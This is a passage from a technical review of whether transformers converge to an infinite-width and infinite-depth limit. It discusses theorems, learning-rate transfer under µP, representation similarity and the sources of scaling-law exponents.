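*Tensor Programs VI* sends the width to infinity first and the depth afterwards. Real networks grow in both directions at once, and the result can depend on the order. Li shows this with a linear network that has no residual connections and takes a single input. Let Φ be the average squared component of the vector at some layer. Each layer of width n multiplies Φ by a random factor:

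new Φ = Φ × (average of n squared draws from a standard bell curve)

The factor averages 1 and typically misses it by about √(2/n). Three routes to infinity give three outcomes:

- If the width becomes infinite first, every factor equals exactly 1, and Φ stays the same through any number of layers.
- If the depth becomes infinite at a fixed width, the product of all the factors falls to zero.
- If both grow in a fixed ratio τ = L/n, Φ stays random. Its logarithm approaches a bell curve with a mean of −τ and a variance of 2τ.

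The third route is the proportional limit. With as many layers as components (τ = 1), about two thirds of networks have a Φ within a factor of four of the median. With 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the typical spread is about 12 per cent. In this simple model, a network of ordinary proportions is close to the width-first limit, but repeatedly adding layers without adding width would move it away from that limit.

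Because randomness remains in the limit, these networks converge only in the weaker sense that applies to untrained attention layers. Their distribution approaches a fixed distribution, but individual networks still differ from one another.

The distortions from nonlinearities also compound on this route. The remedy is to make each nonlinearity closer to linear as the network grows. Noci, Li and colleagues applied this idea to attention in *The Shaped Transformer* (2023), and according to Li it fixed both rank collapse and the vanishing signal to queries and keys.

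Li, Hanin and Noci have since extended the theory from untrained networks to one step of training. They find that the learning rate must scale as 1/L, and that the network learns features at this rate. The individual updates are smaller than under µP, but if they were any larger, the network's measures of similarity between inputs would diverge. In preliminary experiments, the best learning rate carried over between sizes. The theory does not yet cover longer training or transformers.

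### What the 2026 theorems cover

Four papers from 2026 treat depth as a continuous variable, like time, along which the tokens move. *Homogenized Transformers* and *Stochastic Scaling Limits and Synchronization by Noise in Deep Transformer Models* (Agazzi, Bruno and colleagues) study untrained networks. *Uniform Scaling Limits in AdamW-Trained Transformers* and *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues) include training.

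All their main theorems let every token draw on the whole input, as image models do. Models that generate text instead need causal attention, in which a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, because they must predict each token without access to the tokens that follow.

| Work | Stage | Network | What grows | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Homogenized Transformers* | Untrained | Attention and normalisation | Depth, while each layer's step shrinks | Width, number of tokens |
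| Agazzi and colleagues | Untrained | Attention with the same weights in every layer, plus random per-token networks | Depth and the size of the per-token networks, then the number of tokens | Width |
| *Uniform Scaling Limits* | Training with AdamW | Attention only, no normalisation | Depth and number of heads | Width, head dimension, training steps |
| Barboni and colleagues | Idealised gradient descent | Attention only, with fixed key matrices | Depth and heads, treated as infinite | Width, training data |

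None of the four theorems covers increases in width. Developers usually add heads by making a model's internal vectors longer, but these theorems assume that the vectors stay the same length as heads are added.

*Uniform Scaling Limits* comes closest to a proof that trained transformers converge, since AdamW (Adam with a steady pull of the weights towards zero) is the standard optimiser for language models. With a residual multiplier of 1/L, it proves that after a given number of training steps the gap between a finite transformer and the limiting one is at most:

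C × (1/L + 1/(L^(1/3) H^(1/2)))

H is the number of heads and C is a constant. The bound holds for every input in a bounded region, including inputs that never appeared in training, and does not get worse as the text gets longer. However, at a fixed depth, making the second term ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many heads. C also depends on the number of training steps, which this theorem holds fixed, as do those on width.

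Barboni and colleagues analyse the infinite network directly. They prove that its training reaches the lowest possible loss on a finite dataset if the initial loss is small enough and the attention layers can tell the training examples apart in a certain technical sense. The proof covers the convergence of a single training run and does not show that networks converge as they grow.

The results on untrained networks show that a limit can be well defined and still be bad. In *Homogenized Transformers*, the randomness that remains at infinite depth is proportional to η²L/H, where η is the multiplier on each layer, L is the number of layers and H is the number of heads. With η = 1/L, the randomness vanishes and the limit is deterministic. With η = 1/√L and a fixed number of heads, it remains, so the two multipliers again lead to different limits.

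Tokens can cluster in this random limit even though every layer has its own independent weights. When attention is nearly even and the width is large, the average similarity u between tokens follows a simple equation, in which t is rescaled depth:

du/dt = u(1 − u)

Starting from 0.1, the similarity passes 0.9 at t = 4.4 and then approaches 1. Sharper attention can greatly slow this convergence, because each token then draws mainly on one other token instead of on a shared average.

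Agazzi and colleagues find that the per-token networks can also cause clustering. All the tokens in a layer pass through the same random function, which can pull them together if its effect is strong enough relative to attention. They also prove that the limit is the same whether depth or the size of the per-token networks goes to infinity first. The limit therefore depends on the route to it only for particular architectures and scalings, and suitable residual multipliers can remove this dependence.

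### Longer contexts

Developers also extend the context, the number of tokens that a model can read at once. This leaves the layers unchanged, but each head has more tokens to attend to. A head converts its scores into shares of attention with softmax, the same exponential-and-divide step that turns output scores into probabilities. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than the others, which all score the same. Its share of attention is 60 per cent in a context of 100 tokens, 1.5 per cent in one of 10,000, and 0.015 per cent in one of a million. If scores are bounded, attention therefore spreads towards a plain average as the context grows.

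A head can compensate by multiplying all its scores by a factor β, the inverse temperature, before taking exponentials. To keep half the attention on the relevant token, that token's scaled score must exceed the others by the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens, which is 4.6 for a context of 100 and 13.8 for a million. In this simple case, β must grow in proportion to log n, where n is the context length. Earlier theoretical work reached the same rate.

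*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single relevant token with n random keys spread over a sphere in d dimensions around a fixed query. Only keys within about 1/√β of the query receive comparable shares of attention. The expected number of such keys is proportional to n × β^(−(d−1)/2), so β must grow as n^(2/(d−1)) to keep that number constant.

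This critical rate depends heavily on the dimension. In three dimensions, β must grow in proportion to the context length. In 128 dimensions, β needs to grow by only about 11 per cent when the context goes from a thousand tokens to a million, whereas the logarithmic rule would double it. Bruno and colleagues attribute the difference to how the competing scores are distributed, so there may be no single correct rate for all heads and texts.

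If β grows more slowly than the critical rate, each head averages over more and more tokens, and no single token keeps a noticeable share of the attention. If β grows faster, the nearest key takes all the attention. At the critical rate, a few keys keep substantial shares, which vary randomly from one context to another even in the limit. But the head's output approaches the same vector in all three regimes as long as β grows at all, because a longer random context contains keys closer and closer to the query. These theorems describe one head with given weights, so they don't establish what rate a trained model would need.

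### What a fixed transformer cannot tell apart

Such averaging can leave a causal transformer unable to distinguish two different texts. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a text with a copy that has the last token repeated. If the effect of position fades with distance, the model's final vectors for the two become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so beyond some length the two vectors are identical and the model must give the same answer to both.

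Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a more general result for any fixed causal transformer with continuous operations and bounded position signals. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ, the same at every prompt length, such that if two equally long prompts end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the model's output probabilities differ by at most ε.

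One consequence is that a model that predicts an endless run of zeros correctly, with a steady margin of confidence, cannot also learn the sequence 1010010001…, in which each gap between ones is one zero longer than the last. The ones become so rare that a long stretch of this sequence differs from all zeros in less than a fraction δ of its positions, and the model keeps predicting zero where a one is due. For the same reason, no single transformer of this kind can learn every repeating pattern. For example, if its δ for the all-zero sequence is 1 per cent, it must fail on a pattern with a one at every 200th position.

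Pasten and colleagues gave several language models a prompt of 190 zeros and changed one of them at random. In 100 such trials per model, the predicted next token never changed. Multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length made the models more sensitive. The work on temperature recommends this kind of correction.

These limits apply to a single network as its input grows. The fraction δ depends on the network, so a larger transformer could have a smaller δ and distinguish prompts that a smaller one cannot. The theorem therefore sets no fixed limit on what transformers can do at any given input length as they are scaled up.

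### How many limits there are

Theorists have described at least nine limits for growing networks or contexts. Three come from width: the kernel limit, the limit of infinitely large heads and the limit of infinitely many heads. Two more come from the two residual multipliers, one is the proportional limit, and three are the temperature regimes for long contexts. The total is higher if each ratio of depth to width is counted as a separate limit.

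None of these results covers a causal transformer with both attention and per-token networks, trained with Adam, whose width, depth, data and training steps all grow together. Bordelon and colleagues come closest on the architecture, and *Uniform Scaling Limits* comes closest on the optimiser, but neither covers both. These theorems therefore do not show whether a limiting network exists for the series of models that developers build.

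## Whether trained transformers of different sizes come to agree

Without a theorem, researchers can still look for a limiting network by training transformers of several sizes and comparing their outputs on particular texts as well as their average loss.

### Networks of different widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained image and language networks of increasing width under µP, with the same data in the same order at every width. The language models were four-layer transformers that learned to fill in masked tokens in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in a single pass through the text. Vyas and colleagues compared the models' losses, attention patterns, and scores for the correct token in held-out passages.

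All three became more consistent as width increased. The scores moved steadily towards those of the widest model, the gap between successive widths shrank, and the attention patterns of the wide models were nearly identical. The width needed for consistency depended on the task. On CIFAR-5M, networks with a width of 128 matched wider ones throughout training. On ImageNet, this required a width of about 512, and on Wikitext-103, about 4,000. Large language models can be wider than that. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288.

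These transformers got wider by having larger heads, while the number of heads stayed fixed. They may therefore have been approaching the limit that Bordelon and colleagues warn against, in which all the heads in a layer do the same thing.

One experiment came closer to how developers train language models. Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers, starting from a 125-million-parameter design, on 2.5 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They compared only the loss curves, which coincided early in training. The narrower models then fell behind, while the curves of wider models coincided for longer.

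So a network follows the limit for a number of training steps that grows with its width. Whether larger models get closer to the limit by the end of training depends on how much longer they train. If a developer keeps the batch size and the number of tokens per parameter fixed, doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of steps. The C4 curves do not show whether the period of agreement grows that fast. Vyas and colleagues restrict their claim to a fixed training time and leave open what happens when width and training time grow together.

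They also separated two reasons why narrow networks differ from wide ones. Random starting weights make outputs vary from one network to another, and this variance shrinks in proportion to 1 over the width. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes it. But averages of many narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so the narrow networks also share an error. For example, if four narrow networks assign probabilities of 20, 24, 26 and 30 per cent to the correct token and a wide one assigns 35 per cent, the narrow networks' average is only 25 per cent.

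Vyas and colleagues traced the shared error in a simple network with frozen features, where one can calculate how fast the network learns each pattern in the data. Those speeds hardly depended on width, but in narrower networks more of the task consisted of patterns that the network learns slowly. The similarity measures of trained image networks showed the same difference.

Shrinking gaps between successive widths do not prove convergence, as the running total of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on shows. Vyas and colleagues therefore fitted the final training losses on Wikitext-103 and ImageNet with this formula, in which N is the width:

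Loss = C·N^(−β) + D

They took the very close fits, with exponents β well above zero, as evidence for a limit. This evidence is moderate, because the formula assumes a limiting loss, D, and a good fit shows only that the results at the tested widths are compatible with one. The exponents also varied between tasks and differed from 1, the value theory predicts for small corrections around the infinite-width limit. Late in training, these networks were apparently too far from the limit for that theory to describe them.

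Repeating data weakened the agreement. When image networks were trained many times on the same 200,000 images, their training losses still differed at the largest widths tested, although their test losses converged. When half the labels in a smaller set were randomised, some averages of narrower networks outperformed averages of wider ones. This could matter for language models if developers run short of new text and reuse what they have.

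### Heads, head dimension and depth

Bordelon and colleagues compared different ways of enlarging the small language models mentioned earlier. They started with a model that had four layers of eight heads, each of dimension 8, and increased one of these quantities at a time, up to 128 heads, a head dimension of 128 or 64 layers. The table shows how the loss on C4 changed under each rule for dividing the attention scores, where N is the head dimension.

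| What grew | Division by N | Division by √N |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | Clear improvement | Similar improvement, slightly lower loss |
| Head dimension | About the same improvement as from more heads | Much larger improvement |
| Depth | Little or no improvement | Little or no improvement |

As the number of heads grew, the losses seemed to settle near 5 nats per token. At that loss, a model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 0.7 per cent, so these models were very weak. Depth, head dimension and training time also stayed fixed, so the levelling off is little evidence of where transformers end up when developers increase everything.

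Bordelon and colleagues recorded which inputs each model represented as similar. After training, these patterns were almost the same under both ways of dividing the scores. They differed slightly at large head dimensions, where the losses differed considerably. Two transformers can therefore organise their inputs in much the same way and still differ in how well they predict text.

### Learning-rate transfer as an indirect test

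Comparing outputs across many large models takes a lot of compute. But developers often check whether the best learning rate for a small model is also best for a large one, and it should be if the models approach a limit. If the curve of final loss against learning rate approaches a fixed curve with a single lowest point as width grows, its own lowest point must approach that one.

Hayou (2025), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gives the first proof of this for networks with many layers. The simplest case has L trainable weight matrices, one training example with target y, and one training step. The network's output after that step is a polynomial in the learning rate η:

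f(η) = f₀ + φ₁η + φ₂η² + … + φ_L η^L

As the width goes to infinity, the initial output f₀ and all the coefficients from φ₂ onwards go to zero, while φ₁ approaches L·s·y, where s is the average squared component of the input. The output after one step therefore approaches η·L·s·y, which equals the target y when η = 1/(L·s). If s is 1, this best learning rate is 1/3 for three matrices and 1/27 for twenty-seven. At finite width n, the best rate differs from 1/(L·s) by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

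After more steps, the higher powers of η no longer vanish, but their coefficients approach fixed values. The best learning rate then approaches a fixed, non-zero value if the limiting loss curve has a single lowest point. Hayou proves that under the standard parameterisation, the best rate after one step instead goes to zero. The proofs cover networks without nonlinearities or attention, trained by plain gradient descent on a squared-error loss, with fixed data and a fixed number of steps. In Hayou's experiments, nonlinear networks trained with Adam behaved similarly.

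*An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (Lingle, 2024) tested learning rate transfer on transformers of up to 10 billion parameters. The four models in the largest experiment had 12 layers each and trained on 190 billion tokens of C4. The table gives their validation losses in nats per token at three base learning rates, which μP adjusts for width.

| Parameters | Width | Rate 1/256 | Rate 1/64 | Rate 1/16 |
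|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 128 | 3.791 | **3.766** | 3.814 |
| 40 million | 512 | 3.016 | **2.983** | 3.004 |
| 600 million | 2,048 | 2.513 | **2.459** | 2.466 |
| 10 billion | 8,192 | 2.238 | **2.167** | 2.169 |

The same rate was best at every size. In a separate experiment with the standard parameterisation, the best of the tested rates fell from 1/64 at a width of 128 to 1/1,024 at a width of 2,048. Transfer under µP was only approximate. Using 1/16 instead of 1/64 raised the loss by 0.048 nats in the smallest model and 0.002 in the largest, and a finer grid of rates showed that the best rate drifted slightly with width.

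The table also shows that transfer reveals little about the distance to a limit. The smallest model already had nearly the right learning rate, yet its loss was 1.6 nats higher than the largest model's. Even going from 600 million to 10 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.29 nats.

### Why the learning rate settles before the loss

*Tensor Programs V* left this difference unexplained. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, first show what a limit guarantees. Near its lowest point, a smooth loss curve is roughly a parabola, so missing the best learning rate by a small amount b raises the loss by about b². So if the best loss at some width is a distance a from its limit, the best learning rate is at most about √a from its own limit.

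This guarantee is weak because the gap in the learning rate might shrink only tenfold when the gap in loss shrinks a hundredfold. Ghosh and colleagues show that, in this worst case, tuning a small model and reusing its learning rate is no more efficient in the long run than tuning the large model directly. Transfer saves compute only if the learning rate converges faster than guaranteed.

Two of their examples show that it need not. In one, a two-layer network under µP, the learning rate that was best at widths up to 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider networks, so a best rate that has stayed the same over several widths can still change. In the other, a network that learned to tell whether a point lay inside a ball, the best rate kept drifting upwards, and its estimated convergence was no faster than the guarantee.

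Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer transformers in the style of Meta's Llama on WikiText-103, with widths from 128 to 2,048. At each step, they split the reduction in loss into the part due to the 60 most influential directions of change in each weight matrix and the part due to all other directions. The first part was nearly the same at every width and made up most of the total reduction. The second part grew with width, especially late in training, but depended less on the learning rate.

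This would explain why the learning rate tuned at width 128 was almost ideal at every larger width, even though the loss was converging slowly. The best learning rate would depend mainly on a part of training that has nearly converged, while further gains would come from a part that has not. In these models, the reducible part of the loss fell roughly as 1/√n with width n, so doubling the width removed only about 30 per cent of it. The evidence for this explanation is qualitative, because measuring the convergence rates precisely would have taken too much compute. With Muon, a newer optimiser, the gains were spread over more directions and the learning rate transferred less well.

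### When µP's assumptions fail

Transfer can also happen for reasons unrelated to the µP limit. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how much each training step changes the output of a layer, relative to the output's current size. This is the product of two factors:

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

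The alignment ratio measures how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. At the start of training, the weights are random but the update is built from the inputs, so the ratio is proportional to the square root of the width. In a network 16 times as wide, the ratio is 4 times as large, so µP makes the relative change in the weights a quarter as large.

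In Llama-style models, this held only briefly before the ratio fell to about 1 at every width. One reason is that trained weights consist largely of earlier updates, so they line up with the inputs about as well as the next update does. Another is that µP assumes the update due to a token mainly affects the layer's output for that token, but the batches contained about a million tokens and the layers had at most 6,144 inputs. If the tokens were unrelated, the updates due to all the other tokens would together affect that output about 13 times as much as the token's own update.

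Once the ratio is 1 at every width, the relative change in the weights should also be the same at every width. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, can ensure this. Late in training with AdamW, the relative change is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. For a network 16 times as wide, µP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative change ends up a quarter of what it should be. If the developer multiplies λ by 16, which Kosson and colleagues call independent scaling, the change is the same at both widths.

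They trained models of up to about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. The learning rate transferred well with independent scaling and poorly without it. In this account, µP mainly helps by keeping the first updates of wide networks small, as a gradual warm-up of the learning rate would. Kosson and colleagues tested this by replacing µP's scaling with an exponential warm-up. The learning rate again transferred well, but training was less stable at high learning rates.

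These results are consistent with the theorems about µP, which assume that the batch and the number of steps stay fixed as the width goes to infinity, but they show that real training soon leaves those conditions. They also leave open the possibility of some other limit, since with the right weight decay the layers' outputs changed at similar rates in narrow and wide networks. But learning-rate transfer can no longer count as evidence that large language models are close to the µP limit in particular.

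*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. For transformers trained with AdamW, µP differs from the standard parameterisation in four ways. Kalra and Barkeshli tested all 16 combinations on models with widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about a billion parameters. Nearly all of µP's advantage came from one change, a higher learning rate for the word embeddings. With that change alone, the standard parameterisation transferred about as well as µP.

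Even without it, the best base learning rate approached a finite value once they divided the actual rate by the width. The main defect was unstable training, which made the losses harder to predict. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) also reports that suitable learning rates for each layer improved every parameterisation tested, and that existing theory would often have excluded the best choices. Several parameterisations can therefore give orderly behaviour over the widths researchers can test, so researchers cannot tell from transfer which limit, if any, the networks are approaching.

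Kalra and Barkeshli also increase training time with model size, using 20 tokens per parameter, which is closer to a joint limit than the experiments with a fixed number of steps. Most parameterisations then extrapolated to nearly the same final loss. Widening the models made a mistake in the learning rate less harmful without weight decay, but not with stronger weight decay. Scaling weight decay differently reduced the drift in the best learning rate, but the curve of loss against learning rate still changed shape with width. These models had therefore not yet settled on a fixed curve, though wider ones might.

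### Failures that do not count against a limit

Some failures have more ordinary causes, such as noise in a very narrow model. In one of Lingle's tests, the learning rate stopped transferring from the smallest model when Lingle divided attention scores by √N instead of N. But the head dimension N was 128 at every width, so the two rules differed only by a constant factor and are equivalent in an infinite-width theory. Transfer returned when Lingle used more precise arithmetic and averaged three runs.

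Learning-rate transfer can also fail when a growing network becomes able to fit all its training data. Around that size, test error can rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) finds that the best learning rate for test performance changes sharply across this transition but stays fairly constant on either side of it. Weight decay and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) each made transfer more reliable.

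A jump of this kind is compatible with a limit, because a sequence's limit does not depend on what happens at any one size. It is a problem for extrapolation, though, because a learning rate tuned on models before the jump is wrong for models after it. Language models trained only once on most of their text are less likely to show such a jump, because they do not fit their training data exactly, but heavy reuse of text could change that.

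### Comparing independently trained models

The experiments above vary the size of one design while keeping the data and training method the same. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) makes a broader claim, that models with different designs and training data also become more alike as they improve. It proposes that the internal representations of neural networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality.

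Researchers cannot directly compare the internal vectors of two such models, because the vectors may have different numbers of components and different random starting weights put the same information in different components. They instead compare which inputs each model represents as similar. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) makes a table for each model of the similarities between all pairs of inputs, removes the averages, and measures how closely the two tables match on a scale from 0 to 1. Another method finds each input's nearest neighbours in both models and measures how many they share. If a photograph of a dog has ten nearest neighbours in each model and three are the same, the overlap is 0.3.

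Huh and colleagues used the second method on 78 image models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared language models with image models, using pictures and their captions. Better language models matched image models more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues said they could not tell whether the remaining gap was mostly noise or a real difference.

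Size alone can raise some of these scores. Suppose two networks turn 1,000 inputs into random vectors. If the vectors have very many components, any two are nearly at right angles, so in both tables of similarities, each input is similar only to itself. The tables then match even though the networks have nothing in common. The expected CKA score is about 0.09 for vectors with 100 components, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.91 for 10,000.

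Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) address this problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle the inputs of one model, recompute the score to see how high it would be by chance, and correct the original score for this. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained, including between image and language models, but agreement about the distances between them did not. The evidence therefore supports a narrower hypothesis, that models come to share local neighbourhoods.

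For language models with the same vocabulary, researchers can avoid this difficulty by comparing the predicted probabilities themselves. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, using several training runs with different random seeds at each size. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra surprise, in nats, from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct. It is zero only if the two models make identical predictions.

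At the start of training, all the models gave nearly uniform probabilities. They then quickly became more alike, probably because every run learns early on how common each token is. After that they diverged sharply. Finally, all but the smallest slowly became more alike again, and this happened faster in larger models. This suggests that larger models depend less on their random starting weights, at least up to 410 million parameters. Agreement was stronger on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of" than on rare tokens and content words.

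### Agreement without a fixed endpoint

Models of the same size can agree with one another even if their predictions change with every increase in size. Suppose that, at one point in a text, every small model gives the right token a probability of 20 per cent, every medium-sized model 35 per cent and every large model 50 per cent. Models trained from different seeds agree perfectly at each size, but these three values do not show whether the probability approaches a limit as size increases, or what that limit would be.

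Trained models can also agree because each closely matches the distribution of the same text, whether or not they approach an infinite-size limit. If two models each have an excess loss of 0.02 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality implies that, on average, each misplaces at most 10 per cent of the probability and their predictions differ by at most 20 per cent.

To test for a fixed endpoint, we would need to compare the outputs of successively larger models while increasing training time with size, as happens in practice. Vyas and colleagues compared outputs across sizes, but at a fixed training time. Kalra and Barkeshli let training time grow, but compared losses. Fehlauer and colleagues compared seeds within each size.

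## What the shape of loss curves says about a limit

Comparing networks of different sizes has not settled whether transformers approach a limit, but the loss curves may provide more evidence. In 2026, Li raised the possibility that a scaling law is the rate at which networks approach a limit as they grow. If so, the law's exponent measures how fast they approach it.

### Scaling laws as rates of convergence

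Li's first analogy is the central limit theorem, in which the distribution of a rescaled sum approaches the bell curve as more quantities are added. The gap between the distribution and the curve shrinks as n^(−α), where n is the number of quantities and α depends on how common extreme values are. If extreme values are rare enough, α is 1/2, and a hundredfold increase in n cuts the gap to a tenth. More frequent extreme values can make α much smaller. At α = 0.05, the same increase in n removes only about 21 per cent of the gap.

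The second analogy is solving a differential equation in n small steps. The computer treats the rate of change as constant within each step, so α here depends on how smoothly that rate varies over time. Li ran this calculation with α set to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the errors fell with those exponents.

In both cases the limit exists however small α is, so the small exponents of language models aren't evidence against a limit. They might only mean that something about text or training is rough. But mathematicians can prove that the bell curve and the exact solution exist before they work out the rate. Researchers have a power law for transformers but haven't proved that there is a limit.

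According to Simon and colleagues, finding a general benefit of finite size that developers could not obtain in any other way would refute the idea that practical networks approximate infinite ones.

### Why fixed-data limits do not answer the question

Most proved limits assume a fixed amount of data and a fixed number of training steps, but developers increase both as they scale. Compute is roughly proportional to width² × depth × batch size × steps, so doubling the width while keeping the number of tokens per parameter constant takes about sixteen times the compute. The wider layers account for a factor of four, and the additional text accounts for another factor of four.

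A scaling law with separate terms for model size and data shows why this matters:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss floor, and the other letters are fitted constants. If N goes to infinity at a fixed D, the loss approaches E + B·D^(−b), so the infinitely large network and its loss depend on the amount of data. The theorems describe how networks approach one such limit, but developers add data as they scale, so the limit changes along their loss curves.

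Simon and colleagues add that an infinitely large network can fit any fixed dataset perfectly, so this kind of limit does not reproduce scaling laws across model sizes. They think a theory of compute-optimal training will probably need a joint limit, in which data grow in proportion to parameters. Such a limit can depend on the ratio of data to parameters, so training on 20 tokens per parameter might lead to a different endpoint from training on 200.

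### Two sources of power laws

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, distinguish two ways in which loss can fall as a power law.

In variance-limited scaling, the data stay fixed and the network approaches its infinite-width limit. Suppose the output of a network of width n is the limit's output plus a random deviation of about 1/√n. The deviations are as likely to help as to hurt, so to a first approximation their effects on the average loss cancel, leaving the average squared deviation, which is about 1/n. Doubling the width therefore halves the distance to the limiting loss. The same reasoning gives a gap of about 1/D when the model stays fixed and the dataset size D grows, so the exponent is 1 in both cases, for any architecture and dataset. Bahri and colleagues argue from the kernel limit, but expect this rate wherever predictions concentrate smoothly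 around a limit.

In resolution-limited scaling, the growing resource is the bottleneck, and the exponent depends on the data. Sharma and Kaplan (2022, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*) and Bahri and colleagues treat the data as lying on a surface with relatively few dimensions, d. For example, photographs of one cup that differ only in angle and brightness form a two-dimensional surface, however many pixels they have. A trained model predicts well near its training examples, so its loss depends on the distance from a new input to the nearest training example. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, or 4 times as many in two dimensions and about a trillion times in forty.

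If the model fits straight segments between examples, its error grows as the square of the distance, and its squared error grows as the fourth power. The loss then falls as:

D^(−4/d)

With 40 dimensions, the 4/d rule gives an exponent of 0.1. Similar reasoning applies to parameters if each additional parameter lets the model divide the surface into smaller regions. Bahri and colleagues found that small networks trained to imitate another network followed the rule, but the relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. Adding noise to the images changed the exponents, but merging image categories into broader ones did not, which fits the idea that the structure of the inputs matters most.

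Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling can both occur in the same family of models. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) points out that the scarce resource always has a resolution-limited exponent and the plentiful one a variance-limited exponent. If data are scarce, adding width shrinks the gap between the loss and its fixed-data limit with an exponent of 1, while adding data lowers that limit much more slowly.

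### What the measured exponents favour

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) reports that measured exponents are often around 0.1 across many architectures, tasks and datasets. Variance-limited scaling predicts larger exponents, 1 for data and 1/2 for parameters, because width at fixed depth is proportional to the square root of the parameter count. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary in *Theoretical models that predict scaling laws*, Bahri and colleagues argue that networks typically train in the resolution-limited setting.

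Compute exponents can be compared more directly with the curves that forecasters extend. In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) fitted an exponent of 0.091 to their own language models and used one of 0.177 that Microsoft had fitted to a separate series. The table compares these with the exponent of 0.048 that Henighan and colleagues reported for language, and with the exponent that a gap of 1/width would produce.

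| Case | Exponent for compute | Excess loss removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/width, data and steps fixed | 0.5 | 68% |
| 1/width, tokens growing with parameters, depth fixed | 0.25 | 44% |
| 1/width, tokens growing with parameters, depth growing with width | 0.17 | 32% |
| Henighan and colleagues | 0.048 | 10% |
| Bu and colleagues | 0.091 | 19% |
| Microsoft's series | 0.177 | 33% |

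The theory predicts only the first row. The next two rows show what would happen if the 1/width rate still held as the data also grew, which no theorem establishes. The exponents of 0.048 and 0.091 are too small for any of these cases, although 0.048 comes from a fit without a floor, which lowers the exponent. Microsoft's exponent is close to the third row, and its series did keep the ratio of width to depth constant. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that a compute exponent alone is not always enough to identify the kind of scaling.

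The variation between measured exponents is better evidence, because they differ severalfold and variance-limited exponents do not depend on the data or the architecture. The exponents that Vyas and colleagues fitted for width also varied.

This favours the resolution-limited account, in which a scaling law mostly reflects how quickly models resolve the structure of text. The law would still describe a rate of convergence, but models would be converging on the probabilities in the text itself, and networks with quite different internal workings could approach them. The conclusion is tentative because the derivation assumes smooth functions on a simple surface. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how such theories apply to large language models.

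Other accounts also trace the exponent to the data. In *Scaling Laws Are Redundancy Laws*, Bi and Calhoun (2025) derive it from how quickly the strength of successive patterns in the data falls, and argue that finite width changes the constants in the law but not the exponent. Their formula is hard to apply as published because they assume that the strength of the i-th pattern falls as i^(−1/β) but describe a larger β as a steeper fall, when it makes the fall shallower. Simon and colleagues list other possible sources of the exponent, including how networks pack many features into few dimensions, and note that the architecture and optimiser may matter too.

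*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review by Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), calls the structure of the data a leading hypothesis for why loss curves follow power laws. It warns that the exponents are not universal constants, because they can change with how the data is preprocessed and whether the network learns features. The power-law form might also be partly an artefact of overly constrained fits.

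### Scaling collapse

Each training run produces a whole loss curve, of which the final loss is only one point. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* that these curves have nearly the same shape at every model size if training time grows with the model. They regard this as evidence for a joint limit in model size and training time.

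They trained three-layer transformers with widths from 768 to 2,048 and about 10 million to 80 million parameters, using Adam under µP. The transformers learned to predict either the brightness of each pixel in greyscale images from CIFAR-5M or the next character in written records of chess games. A third experiment used fully connected networks to learn an artificial mathematical function. None of the tasks involved ordinary text.

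For each size, Qiu and colleagues estimated the compute-optimal training length from runs with five random seeds. They then rescaled each loss curve with this formula:

normalised loss at x = (loss at x − floor) / (final loss − floor)

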